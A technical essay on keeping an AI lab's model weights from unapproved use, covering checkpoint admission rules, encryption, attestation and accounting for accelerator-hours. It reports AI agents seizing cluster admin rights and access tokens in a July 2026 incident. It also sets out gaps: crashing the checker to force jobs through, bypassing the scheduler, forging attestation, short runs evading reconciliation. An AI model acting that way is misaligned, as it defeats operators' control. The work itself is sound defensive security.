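Google has been extending BAB to models. According to its white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, the company was still adopting signed records of model origin in 2024 and aimed to check all its models against the signing keys it expected. The paper also notes that restarting a training run is expensive, so many training libraries let staff feed new data or code into a run that is already under way. A job that matches its request exactly at admission can therefore later use data or code that the request didn't include.

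### Three ways to check the weights as well

A lab can require each job to declare the digest of its checkpoint, have a trusted loader verify the weights before use, or set up storage to release weights only to jobs that admission control has accepted.

Declaring the digest takes the fewest resources of these options. The rule compares a short string with the registry and can refuse a job before it occupies any accelerators. But a declaration alone doesn't guarantee that the program will load the declared weights. Kubernetes image volumes can link the declaration more closely to the files the program receives. They became stable in version 1.36, according to Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*. The lab packages the weights in the same format as a container image and names the package in the job request, and the cluster makes its contents available to the program as a folder. Kubernetes'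 *KEP-4639*, the design proposal, includes model weights among the intended uses, partly because this keeps them separate from the program that serves them.

With image volumes, the request determines what appears in that folder. The lab still has to write its own admission rule, because the built-in check skips these volumes. If each machine downloads the whole package at ten gigabytes per second, a two-terabyte model takes 200 seconds to arrive and fills two terabytes of disk on every machine. Unless something else prevents it, the program can still read a different checkpoint over the network.

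A trusted loader computes digests of the weights themselves, compares them with the signed manifest, and lets the model server start only if they match. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early tool that adds a verification step to a job and keeps the main program from starting if the step fails. Sigstore labelled the tool alpha in that announcement, and it checks only jobs that carry a certain label. A lab using it would need a first-phase admission rule that puts the label on every job, since people will forget to add it and some may leave it off deliberately.

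Weights on shared storage could also change after they are verified but before they are used, so a better loader would verify each piece while copying it into accelerator memory. With enough parallel streams, hashing adds only seconds. That delay is acceptable for most jobs, especially those that run all day, but it would annoy someone running a one-minute test.

Programs that researchers write themselves are harder to restrict. Anyone who can change a program can also change how it loads weights, so the loader protects experimental code much less well than standard model servers, which most staff never edit.

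Having the storage system control access to the weights avoids that problem, because it doesn't depend on the program behaving correctly. When admission control accepts a job, it issues a short-lived credential that lists the digests of the checkpoints the job may read. The storage system checks the credential whenever the program opens a file. If an approved program asks for an unapproved checkpoint, it gets an error message. A job on an old cluster that never checked the registry gets one too, because it has no credential. Google Cloud describes a version of this for user data, which lets service owners restrict the data to jobs that meet particular BAB requirements.

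This takes engineering work, because the lab's storage system has to track which files belong to which digest. The system also can't protect copies kept elsewhere. Google's white paper describes a stricter ideal, in which each job supplies a list of its inputs and outputs, and a sandbox, a closed environment around the program, blocks everything else and records what the job reads and writes. For this to work, the organisation has to make every team run its jobs inside the sandbox. Google considered full sandboxing of training difficult and costly, and was looking at using the storage system's own logs instead.

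For most labs, the best starting point is probably a declared digest combined with storage that enforces the declaration. The trusted loader is worth adding to the standard programs that serve a lab's most capable models, where it would also catch files that someone had altered in storage.

### One request accepted and one refused

Suppose a researcher wants to try a checkpoint on some programming problems. The rule below checks the job request in the second phase of admission control, by which point the request is in its final form.

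```
check(job, sender):
    if job.checkpoint is empty:
        refuse "declare a checkpoint digest, or none"
    if job.checkpoint is none:
        accept, with no access to weights

    record = registry.find(job.checkpoint, job.purpose)
    if there is no record, or it has expired:
        refuse "no current approval for this checkpoint and purpose"
    if sender.team is not in record.teams:
        refuse "approval does not cover this team"
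    if job.program is not in record.programs:
        refuse "approval does not cover this program"

    accept, with access to job.checkpoint until record.expiry
```

On Monday morning the researcher submits a job with last week's reviewed checkpoint, and five minutes later submits another with last night's. The digests here are shortened.

| Field | Request at 10:00 | Request at 10:05 |
|---|---|---|
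| sender.team | Code evaluation | Code evaluation |
| purpose | Coding tests | Coding tests |
| program | 51d0… | 51d0… |
| accelerators | 16 | 16 |
| checkpoint | a83f… | e27b… |
| Result | Accepted | Refused, no current approval |

The two jobs differ only in the `checkpoint` field, so a cluster that checked only the program and the sender would have run both. A helpful refusal would also include a link for requesting a one-day approval, so the researcher can act straight away.

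Some fields are more trustworthy than others. The sender's team comes from authentication, so the researcher cannot type in a different one. The lab can check the program's digest against what the machine fetches. The digest also helps enforce the safeguards in the approval record, since the lab can list only model servers with monitoring built in. The purpose, however, is the researcher's own description. The image check in Kubernetes has a similar weakness, because it does not validate the notes that users attach to their jobs before passing them along. A lab should therefore tie each purpose to an account with only the rights that purpose needs, so that a researcher gains very little by giving a false description.

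The value `none` is for the many jobs that clean data, draw charts or compile software. These jobs start without a review, but they cannot read any weights from storage.

### Why the rule matches digests

Kubernetes lets a job refer to an image by name and version, such as "myimage:v1", or by digest, a hash of the image's contents. The image behind a name and version can change. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got substitute content stored under the name of a trusted container image, although the company found no evidence that any job ran it. A rule that checked the digest would have rejected the substitute, which a rule that checked only the name would have accepted.

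A researcher can write a name such as "latest-reviewed" instead of the checkpoint's 64-character digest. A rule in the first phase of admission control can look up the name and replace it with the digest, which the second phase then checks against the registry. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* does something similar for container images, so that the image a cluster runs is the same one it admitted.

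Even if somebody tampers with the list of names, this arrangement blocks any checkpoint without an approval. The altered list could still point a name to an older checkpoint whose approval is current, which is one reason to make approvals expire quickly. The job's log should record both the name the researcher typed and the digest that replaced it, because otherwise it would be hard to work out later why someone got the wrong model.

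### If the checker stops working

The program that checks jobs against the registry will sometimes crash or become unreachable, so the lab has to decide beforehand what the cluster does when that happens. The cluster can fail open, accepting jobs without the check, or fail closed, refusing them until the program is available again.

Failing open is common. The sample configuration for Kubernetes' image check allows images when the checker fails. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* describes the same behavior as the default in an older version of KEDA, an add-on that adjusts the number of running programs to demand, and explains which setting to change to require the check every time. Failing open may suit checks that mainly catch configuration mistakes, but it is a bad fit for security rules. ControlPlane and CNCF's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026) lists it first among threats to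 clusters that use Kyverno, a popular program for enforcing such rules.

When a cluster fails open, it starts jobs unchecked while the checker is down, so anything that crashes the checker also switches off the rule. Downtime of 0.1 percent, or nearly nine hours a year, might not matter much if outages came at random and nobody knew about them, but a person or an agent who can overload the checker can choose when an outage happens.

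Failing closed also delays new jobs, which have to wait until the checker recovers. Running jobs continue, because admission control acts only when a job starts. The most serious case is a large training run that has to restart after a hardware fault. If faults occur at random about every three hours, a one-hour outage of the checker has a 28 percent chance of coinciding with at least one, which could leave thousands of accelerators idle.

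A lab can avoid most of that cost by giving each training run a signed permit when it first starts. The permit would let the same program resume on the same cluster from checkpoints the run has saved, and the cluster could verify it without contacting the checker. The lab can also run several copies of the checker. If three copies were each down 1 percent of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year. In practice their failures won't be independent, since one bad update can break all of them, so the lab would be wise to update one copy at a time.

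Storing recent decisions also helps. Kubernetes' image check can store an approval for a set period, which is 50 seconds in its sample configuration. A longer period lets the cluster rely on stored approvals through a longer outage, but a withdrawn approval can then stay in effect for up to the full period.

With these measures in place, clusters should refuse to start any job that needs restricted weights while the checker is down. Jobs that declare `none` can still start during that time, provided that storage continues to block their access to weights.

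### Emergency access

Google lets its developers override BAB in an emergency, because restoring a broken service comes first and may require code that nobody has reviewed. The developer sets an emergency flag on the job and must give a justification. BAB logs the details with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service identity. Developers use the same procedure if BAB itself fails and would otherwise block a deployment.

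An AI lab has fewer good reasons to override its rule, because if a new model breaks a product, the lab can usually go back to the previous model, which is already approved. The lab should therefore treat a broken checker separately from a request to run an unapproved checkpoint. If the checker breaks, emergency access can use a recent signed copy of the registry, so that staff can start only approved jobs. Running an unapproved checkpoint should require two people even in an emergency, and an agent should not be able to request or approve it.

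Each grant should cover one job and one digest, and end after a few hours. When the grant expires, the job must stop too. Otherwise, a model that someone started at 2 a.m. to deal with an outage could still be running the following week. BAB's daily check would pick up such a job and notify its owners, but they may be the people who started it and may still find it useful. An extension should require a new request with a new justification.

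Someone outside the team should review every use of emergency access within a working day to find out what ran, what it had access to, and whether the emergency was real. Counting the uses also helps. Two or three a month might be normal, but if one team uses emergency access every few days, either the ordinary rule doesn't fit its work or the team has found a convenient way around it. The lab should fix the rule in the first case and take the access away in the second.

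### Does this slow down research?

Researchers reasonably object that this rule slows down quick experiments. They start many jobs a day, most of which lead nowhere. If a lab runs 10,000 jobs a day and the rule wrongly refuses 1 percent of them, and each wrong refusal wastes half an hour, the lab loses 50 hours of work a day, about as much as six full-time employees do. Lees and Chuvakin call it "a huge challenge" to enforce rules across teams that use different tools in their own ways. Google's white paper also reports that the company's open-source signing library left checkpoint signing off by default, because checkpoints can be huge and signing them can cause delays.

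The usual reply is to sort jobs into tiers, with strict rules for jobs that could do serious harm and looser ones for the rest. Google, for example, lets development and testing jobs without sensitive data run with fewer controls. An AI lab's tiers might look like this.

| What the job does | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Uses no weights, or only small models that the lab has already published | A declared digest or `none`, which the cluster logs |
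| Tests a new checkpoint without tools or internet access | A standing approval for one team, good for one day and up to 16 accelerators |
| Gives a model tools, access to company data, or a part in training its successor | A full approval record for that checkpoint and purpose |

A job's tier should depend on which weights it can read and what the model can reach. The control plane already has the number of accelerators, but that number alone is not a reliable basis for the tiers. A model with a trillion weights needs eleven accelerators at two bytes per weight, so a limit of eight would exclude it, but it fits on six if someone compresses the weights to one byte each. Several small jobs can also work together over the network. A limit on accelerators is still useful for containing mistakes and waste, as long as it applies to a team's small jobs in total.

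Good defaults probably matter as much as the tiers. Google's internal build service automatically signs what it produces, so most developers comply without changing how they work. The training platform's automatic signatures do the same for checkpoints, and the submission tool can fill in the digest, so researchers deal with the rule only when it blocks a job. Lees and Chuvakin recommend having a central team maintain the rules and templates, and making the rules broad enough to cover new projects automatically. If each project has to be added by hand, the newest projects go unprotected the longest, and in an AI lab those often have the newest models.

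Using tiers resolves most of the objection. The check takes very little time, and most jobs would never need a person's decision. Researchers would still face a real delay if they wanted to give a new model tools or access to the company's systems on the day it finished training. That delay is deliberate, because these are the jobs the lab most needs to review. The lab also needs to monitor the looser tiers, because people under deadline pressure will describe their work in whatever way gets it through fastest.

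### Machines and people beyond the rule's reach

Admission control covers only the jobs that pass through it. A lab may have accelerators that its main scheduler doesn't manage, such as those in workstations, rented cloud machines or a half-retired cluster. The lab should first list every machine that could run a model. It should then either put each one under a control plane that enforces the rule or remove its access to restricted weights.

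Someone with direct control of a machine in the cluster can also start a program there without going through the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation, admission control doesn't apply to work started this way, and the cluster's audit log may not record it. Labs can reduce this risk by letting very few people log in to these machines and by recording activity on the machines themselves. A job started this way also has no credential from admission control, so the storage system can deny it access to the weights, but that won't help if the machine already holds a copy for an approved job.

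Cluster administrators are the hardest case because they can change the rule. An ordinary Kubernetes cluster stores admission rules in its own database, where anyone with sufficient rights can delete them. Admission rules can't prevent this, because Kubernetes exempts changes to admission rules from those rules. Otherwise, a faulty rule could block its own repair and lock everyone out.

Kubernetes (2026) introduced a partial solution as an alpha feature in version 1.36 and moved it to beta in version 1.37 in August. The lab stores its most important rules as files on the machines that run the API server. The server loads these files before it accepts any requests, and it won't start if one is invalid. These rules can forbid changes to other rules, and no one can remove them through the API server, whatever their rights there. Someone with access to the files can correct a faulty rule, so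 the lab doesn't get locked out.

Rules in these files can't refer to anything stored in the cluster, so the files are an awkward place to keep a list of approved digests that changes every day. It is easier to give the checker's address in the file, with an instruction to refuse jobs if the checker doesn't respond. Each API server reads its own files, so a lab with several servers also has to keep the files identical on all of them. Kubernetes publishes a digest of the configuration with its performance data, so differences between servers are easy to spot.

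This means that cluster administrator rights are no longer enough to remove the rule, and only someone who can edit files on the control plane's machines can do so. In many organisations the same few people have both kinds of access, so the lab is protected against accidents and stolen administrator accounts but has little protection against the administrators themselves. To protect against them too, it has to give the two roles to different people and require a second person's approval for any change to the files. Stolen or seized rights are a realistic threat, since OpenAI's agents obtained full administrator rights over one of the company's clusters in July 2026.

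## Controlling who and what can read the weights

Someone with administrator rights over a cluster can start a program that admission control never checks. If the lab encrypts its stored weights, that program still cannot run the model without a key, and a separate system controls access to keys. Encryption also prevents a job from running the model on an old cluster that was never connected to the registry, or from an encrypted copy that an approved job left on a machine's disk. It is therefore a second barrier to unapproved runs, and unlike admission control, it still protects the encrypted files when they are moved to another machine.

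Encryption protects weights only as well as the lab controls access to the keys. If every researcher's account can decrypt every checkpoint, encryption protects against stolen disks and little else, so the lab should start by reducing the number of people and programs that can read weights.

### Reducing the number of readers

A lab should keep restricted weights in as few storage locations as it can, since somebody has to keep each location's list of permitted accounts up to date. If a lab runs 10,000 jobs a day, nobody can approve each read, so a job's permission comes from an approval record that two people signed in advance. People seldom need to open the files themselves, and temporary access is enough when they do, for example to repair a damaged checkpoint or move a collection to another data centre.

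Suppose 200 employees each need direct access to the weights for four hours twice a month. If their accounts have standing permissions, which are always active, a thief who steals any one account can read the weights immediately. With temporary grants, only about two accounts have access at an average moment, so a thief who steals one at random has about a 1 percent chance of getting in immediately. The thief could still wait for the account's owner to get access, or request it in the owner's name, so a second person has to review every request.

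### Two-party approval at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system for controlling access to model weights, one of more than 100 new controls that the company introduced for its more capable models. Any employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. If the key requires a touch, an agent working in an employee's account should be unable to log in alone.

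Anthropic presents the rule mainly as protection against the compromise of a single account, and claims only limited protection against insiders. The security standard behind the rule covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, including anyone who can request temporary access to those systems, so Anthropic doesn't promise to stop the people who use the two-party system. The rule still hinders them, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It also listed "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the things it still had to reduce, without saying how many there were.

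OpenAI had described a similar arrangement a year earlier in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). An internal service called AccessManager sent each access request to the approvers specified in the resource's policy. Access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one party, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to suggest narrower roles, because people who cannot find the right role tend to ask for a broad one. Humans checked the suggestions. According to OpenAI, research sometimes required exceptions, with other controls to compensate.

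OpenAI (2025) linked to that article in an update on its voluntary commitments, but the article is best treated as a description of past practice, because the company has rebuilt much of its research environment since July 2026. As part of that work, OpenAI reduced permanent access rights, so some accounts evidently still had them two years after it described AccessManager. It didn't say whether any of those rights covered weights.

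Both systems depend on the second person reading the request. In the example above, 200 employees make 400 requests a month, or about 20 per working day. Ten approvers would get two each, which leaves time to ask why someone needs a particular checkpoint. If the lab shortened each grant from four hours to half an hour, people might have to ask eight times as often, which would give each approver 16 requests a day. Many would probably start approving them without reading. Very short grants can weaken the rule, and changing their length doesn't help if the requester and approver are working together.

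### How envelope encryption works

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, a secret random number that is also needed to unscramble it. If a lab used one key for all its checkpoints, every job would need that key, and a single leak would expose every checkpoint. Envelope encryption instead gives each checkpoint its own data key, which encrypts its files, and uses a master key to encrypt the data keys. The master key stays inside a key service, ideally in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it.

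When the training platform saves a checkpoint, it requests a new data key from the key service. The service generates a random 256-bit number and returns it in two forms, one plain and one encrypted with the master key. The platform encrypts the shards with the plain data key as it writes them, then erases that key from memory. It stores the encrypted data key, which nobody can use without the key service, beside the files.

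Loading the checkpoint later takes four steps.

1. The job's loader reads the encrypted data key from storage and sends it to the key service with the job's credential.
2. The key service finds the checkpoint in the registry and checks whether a current approval record covers this job.
3. If one does, the service decrypts the data key with the master key and returns it over an encrypted connection. If not, it refuses and logs the attempt.
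4. The loader decrypts the shards as it copies them into accelerator memory, checks their digests against the signed manifest, and erases the data key.

The key service handles only a 32-byte key for each checkpoint, not the two terabytes of weights, so it can be small and easy to audit. Even at 10,000 requests a day, it would receive only about one every nine seconds on average.

In the second step, the service should itself check the signatures on the approval record. If it relied on the control plane to report whether a job was approved, a cluster administrator could make the control plane report any job as approved, defeating both barriers at once.

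The manifest should list the digests of the decrypted files. Encrypting the same checkpoint with a new key changes the stored bytes but not those digests, so the lab can change keys without signing or approving the checkpoint again.

Envelope encryption also means that no restricted model can start while the key service is down, so the lab needs several copies of the service, as it does of the admission checker. The lab also needs a backup of the master key, because losing that key means losing every checkpoint. One suitable technique is to split the key into pieces that several people have to combine to rebuild it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) mentions this technique for a different kind of key. The lab can lock the master key's backup in safes in different cities, but it has to keep the weights where the accelerators are. The same article points out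 that weights, unlike the keys it discusses, can't stay offline, because nearly all their value comes from running them.

### Giving the key only to approved software

So far, the key service can identify the account behind a key request but not the program that sent it. A cluster administrator could run their own program under an approved service's account, and its request would look correct. With the data key, the program could run the model without monitoring or save an unencrypted copy of the weights.

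Attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which software a machine has started, closes much of this gap. It works together with confidential computing, in which the job runs inside a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's administrators never have, so they cannot read it.

As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a digest of the software it loads. The key service sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The processor then signs a report containing the software's digest, the random number and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The accelerator signs its own report, covering its firmware and whether its confidential mode is on. The key service checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and checks that the software's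 digest is on a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key, so only the software inside that virtual machine can decrypt it.

The administrator's home-made program has the wrong digest, so it gets no key. The administrator can still start the genuine model server, but its built-in monitoring would at least leave records of the unapproved run.

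OpenAI proposed something similar for accelerators in 2024. Weights would stay encrypted until they reached the accelerator, and each accelerator would have its own cryptographic identity, so that only authorized ones could decrypt a given model. OpenAI called the technology nascent and its success "far from given".

Attestation covers only the software a machine started with. If the model server reads a setting after launch that turns monitoring off, the attestation report doesn't change, so the lab has to lock such settings into the part that the processor measures. The lab also has to take a program off the approved list when someone finds a flaw in it.

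Researchers and agents change experimental code many times a day, so nobody can review each version in time to add its digest to a list. The lab can often avoid this problem by keeping the weights inside a small approved service that experimental code can only send requests to. The service could return answers, or the model's internal values for a researcher studying how it works. It could also accept data for fine-tuning and save the result in encrypted form. AI companies already sell fine-tuning this way, without giving customers the weights. People inventing new training methods or changing the model's structure still need direct access, but they are a much smaller group than everyone who uses a model. The lab should keep agents out of that group where it can.

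### What confidential computing costs

Confidential computing was hard to justify for large models until accelerators began to support it. With that support, it slows inference fairly little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as the model handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200. It also found that adding an attestation layer on top of the confidential virtual machine didn't slow inference, because the layer does nothing once the model is running.

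Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 accelerators, with confidential mode on and off, and changed nothing else.

| Job on one eight-accelerator server | Loss in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one accelerator, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
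| Inference on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Inference with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic on the accelerator. The delays come from encrypting data sent to and between accelerators. Each command from the server took 15.7 microseconds to submit instead of 3.45, which greatly slows software that sends many small commands. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the commands once and replayed them as a single batch, the step took only 4 percent longer. A lab that tries confidential mode with its existing software may therefore conclude that the mode reduces its capacity by a third, even though most of that loss is avoidable.

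Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that develops attestation tools and benefits from low figures. However, Chrapek and Copik's academic results are in the same range, and changing only one thing at a time is a sound method. A bigger problem is that Asad and Grunseid's tests did not go beyond a single server. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a model with two terabytes of weights needs at least two servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and they expect confidential mode to make that communication harder.

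Loading time matters more for a research cluster than for a public product, because researchers switch between checkpoints all day. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping models took longer in confidential mode. On the B200, encrypted data reached each accelerator at about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, sixteen accelerators loading equal shares of a two-terabyte model would need about 13 seconds, which is tolerable unless a job loads hundreds of checkpoints in a row.

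The loss is harder to accept for training. At 10 to 13 percent, a 90-day run would take roughly 9 to 13 days longer, and runs across thousands of accelerators might lose more. A lab would probably do best to start with inference on its most capable models and rely on tighter control of people and machines for training clusters. Weights would still be readable in the training machines' memory, so few people should be able to log in to those machines.

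### Where the hardware protection has failed

None of these measurements show that the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security guarantee holds and measured only its overhead. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about large models, explicitly assumes that the processor and accelerator work as described, and it puts physical attacks out of scope. It also notes that side channels, meaning indirect traces of a computation such as its timing, are common and can leak keys.

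Researchers have broken several versions of this hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, lists two papers from 2026 that describe defeating such protections through physical access to a server's memory, in one case with low-cost equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software alone to extract the root secret behind the keys that sign attestation reports, on the first AMD processors to support the current system. Someone with that secret could make a machine appear to run up-to-date firmware when it did not, and a key service would then send the data key to an unprotected machine.

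These failures hurt a lab less than a customer who rents machines from a stranger. The lab can guard its own buildings, or require its cloud provider to do so, and it can release keys only to a list of individual machines it has inspected. If someone publishes a way to break the security of a processor generation, the lab can remove that generation from the list, provided it has enough other hardware to take over the work. Physical attacks mainly concern technicians and anyone who can bribe them, because a remote intruder or an agent cannot open a server. How many of these protections a lab needs depends on which attackers it wants to withstand, and Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND define their security levels for model weights on the same basis.

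Attestation is still worth having, in my view of the evidence as it stands in these papers, only as one layer among several.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

OpenAI has said publicly that it encrypts the checkpoints of Astra, the model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, but it has described this only in a few phrases. On 7 August 2026, the day after OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that rating, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". On 26 August, its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that the company was "further controlling access to model weights". The September system card mentions "encryption and enhanced access controls" for Astra checkpoints, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the steps that secured internal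 development.

"Encryption" could mean several things here. Large cloud storage services encrypt customers' files by default and decrypt them automatically for any account with permission to read them. This stops someone who steals a disk from reading the files, but it doesn't stop an unapproved job running under a permitted account. OpenAI presented its measure as new, so it probably did more than this, but nothing it has published shows how much more.

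The system card doesn't identify who holds the keys. It could be a separate security team, the administrators of the research clusters or the cloud provider. The card also doesn't specify whether each checkpoint has its own key, whether the key service checks for a current approval, or whether a machine has to prove what software it is running. Its section on security controls describes restrictions on outgoing data, monitoring for theft and an insider-risk programme, but doesn't mention keys.

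OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that might help attackers. That risk is a good reason not to publish configurations, but a weaker reason not to state, for example, that no cluster administrator can obtain an Astra key alone. Attackers would learn very little from such a statement, and everyone else would learn whether the encryption restricts OpenAI's own staff and agents or only outsiders.

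### Replacing keys

Labs replace keys on a schedule, and urgently after a leak. Replacing a key takes far more work at one layer of envelope encryption than at the other.

Replacing the master key is quick because the weights don't have to be re-encrypted. The key service decrypts each data key with the old master key and encrypts it with the new one. A training run with 4,320 checkpoints has about 138 kilobytes of data keys, which take 43 seconds to process at 100 keys per second.

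This does nothing if a data key has leaked, because the files are still encrypted with that key and anyone who has it can read them. The lab has to decrypt the checkpoint and encrypt it again with a new data key. At five gigabytes per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint takes 400 seconds, or about seven minutes. All 4,320 checkpoints take 20 days if the lab processes them one at a time.

| What happened | What the lab has to redo | Time |
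|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement of the master key | Encrypt 4,320 data keys again | Under a minute |
| One data key leaked | Encrypt one checkpoint again | About 7 minutes |
| The master key leaked, with the encrypted data keys | Encrypt every checkpoint again | 20 days in one stream, 7.5 hours in 64 |

The 64 streams would need storage that can read and write 320 gigabytes per second at the same time. Encryption is rarely the limit, since one processor core on the server Asad and Grunseid tested could encrypt almost 14 gigabytes per second. Re-encryption takes five times as long if the checkpoints also contain the data needed to resume training and total ten terabytes each. Deleting unneeded checkpoints helps more than faster storage. A lab that keeps one in ten could finish in two days with one stream.

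The table also shows why each checkpoint should have its own data key. If all the checkpoints in a run shared one key, any leak from any job would put the lab in the situation described in the last row.

New keys don't protect copies made earlier. A backup or forgotten duplicate still opens with the old data key, so the lab also has to find and delete those copies. After the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI began "rekeying" the checkpoints of the model family responsible, which could mean changing the keys at either layer.

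### What encryption leaves exposed

An accelerator can't compute with encrypted numbers at any useful speed, so the weights have to be in readable form somewhere while a model runs. Anyone with full rights over the machine can read them from memory unless the lab uses confidential computing, which lets only the program itself read them. Even then, an attacker could get the weights by exploiting a flaw in the program. The weights can also end up on disk by accident, for instance if the machine saves a program's memory after a crash, so the lab should turn that feature off for jobs with restricted weights.

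Revoking the key does not stop a job that has already decrypted the weights, so the key service, like admission control, can only prevent jobs from starting.

Authorized jobs can also write new copies. An evaluation job could save the decrypted weights to a researcher's scratch folder, and a fine-tuning job has to save new weights. Capping output works well for evaluation jobs. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 words each take up about 60 megabytes, so a cap of one gigabyte per job would rarely interfere with evaluations, but copying two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 jobs. A cap would not work for training jobs, which may legitimately write two terabytes every half hour. The lab should instead allow them to write only to storage that encrypts each file with a new data key and adds the file to the registry with no permissions.

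Encryption can't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers, so the lab has to control it through the approval of training jobs.

The people who run the key service remain the largest risk. A hardware security module stops them from copying the master key, but they don't need a copy if they can change the policy to make the service decrypt whatever they ask for. The lab should therefore require two people for every policy change and divide access so that storage administrators can reach the encrypted files but no keys, key administrators can change the policy but can't reach the files, and cluster administrators can't reach the files or change the policy.

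The credentials that open the key service need as much protection as the keys. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for the company's cloud-hosted secrets service, a type of system that stores passwords and keys. OpenAI did not specify whether that service held any keys to model weights. An ordinary token works for whoever has it, so a key service that accepts one without attestation would release keys to an agent that had obtained a token, just as it would to an approved job.

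Every key release should go into the tamper-evident log, which none of these administrators control. The lab can then compare the log with the jobs that admission control accepted. If 9,000 jobs used restricted weights one day and the key service released 9,050 keys, somebody has to explain the other 50 releases.

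## Finding unapproved runs and withdrawing a checkpoint

If the key service releases a key that matches no accepted job, the lab can investigate using the log, which records the checkpoint, the machine and the time. But some unapproved runs never request a key. A program might load an old unencrypted copy, or use weights that an approved job has already decrypted. To find these runs, the lab has to compare what its machines are doing with what it has permitted.

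### The traces a run leaves

Running a large model affects several systems at once, and each of them shows part of what is going on.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of weight files | A job reading a checkpoint it did not declare | Weights already on the machine's own disk |
| Key releases | Any run that has to decrypt a checkpoint first | Unencrypted copies |
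| Job records | Who started a job and what they declared | Programs that someone started directly on a machine |
| Accelerator use, memory and power | Hardware that is busy or full without a job | Which model is running |
| Network traffic | Large transfers and unfamiliar destinations | Answers that look like any other text |
| Model outputs | What someone is using the model for | Runs without the monitoring software |

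Most of these signals are ambiguous on their own. A data-cleaning job may well read two terabytes from storage, but it doesn't need to copy them straight into the memory of sixteen accelerators.

A lab that measures only how busy its accelerators are could miss a model that stays loaded all week and handles a few requests an hour. Measuring memory use can reveal it, because a two-terabyte model spread over sixteen accelerators takes up 125 of the 192 gigabytes on each, even when idle.

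Power readings are crude but hard to falsify, because a cluster administrator who can delete a job record usually can't change a meter that building staff maintain. If an accelerator draws 1,000 watts at full load and 150 when idle, sixteen of them add 13.6 kilowatts when they start work. That increase would be too small to notice on the main meter of a 100-megawatt data centre, but obvious on a meter for the rack.

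A model's outputs can also help identify it. The lab can regularly send each model server a fixed set of questions and compare its next-word probabilities with those of the approved checkpoint. Small differences between machines are normal, but large ones suggest that the server has loaded different weights or an adapter.

### Accounting for every accelerator-hour

The core procedure is reconciliation, in which every accelerator-hour and every key release has to match an approved job. It has five steps.

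1. Record whether each accelerator is busy and how much of its memory is full, using software that the cluster administrators do not control.
2. Match each accelerator that is busy or holds data to a job that admission control accepted for that machine at that time.
3. Match each job to an approval record that is still current.
4. Match each key release to a job that declared the same checkpoint.
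5. Give whatever is left over to a named person, who has to explain it by a deadline.

The fourth step is also worth doing in the other direction. If a job declared a restricted checkpoint but ran for hours without requesting the checkpoint's key, it got the weights from somewhere else.

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators provides 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. One day's accounts might look like this.

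| Use | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted jobs | 2,208,000 | 92% |
| Idle | 156,000 | 6.5% |
| Repairs and hardware tests | 24,000 | 1% |
| Unexplained | 12,000 | 0.5% |

The unexplained hours could have ordinary causes, such as lost readings, crashed programs that never released their machines, or clocks that record different end times for a job. But even with 99.5 percent of the hours accounted for, the remaining 12,000 accelerator-hours are enough to run 62 eight-accelerator servers all day. Each server is only 0.008 percent of the fleet. The two-terabyte model needs two servers, so 31 copies of it could be running undetected. If the lab cut the unexplained share to 0.05 percent, three copies could still run undetected.

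Watching the total for sudden changes doesn't help much either. One copy of the model adds 384 unexplained hours a day, which would be hard to notice if the total typically varies by 1,000 from day to day. Even if the daily totals vary independently around a stable average, the copy would have to run for about two months before the average rose by three times its standard error.

The lab should therefore account for accelerator time on each server separately. Spread evenly over 12,500 servers, the unexplained time is about one accelerator-hour per server per day. A server that runs all day without a job has 192, so it stands out. The lab can run this check every few minutes if it deals with errors in the readings. Checking every server every five minutes means 3.6 million comparisons a day, and if one in 10,000 is wrong, staff get 360 false alerts. Requiring three mismatches in a row removes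 nearly all the random errors and leaves mainly broken sensors, which need repair anyway. However, this rule can miss runs of less than ten minutes.

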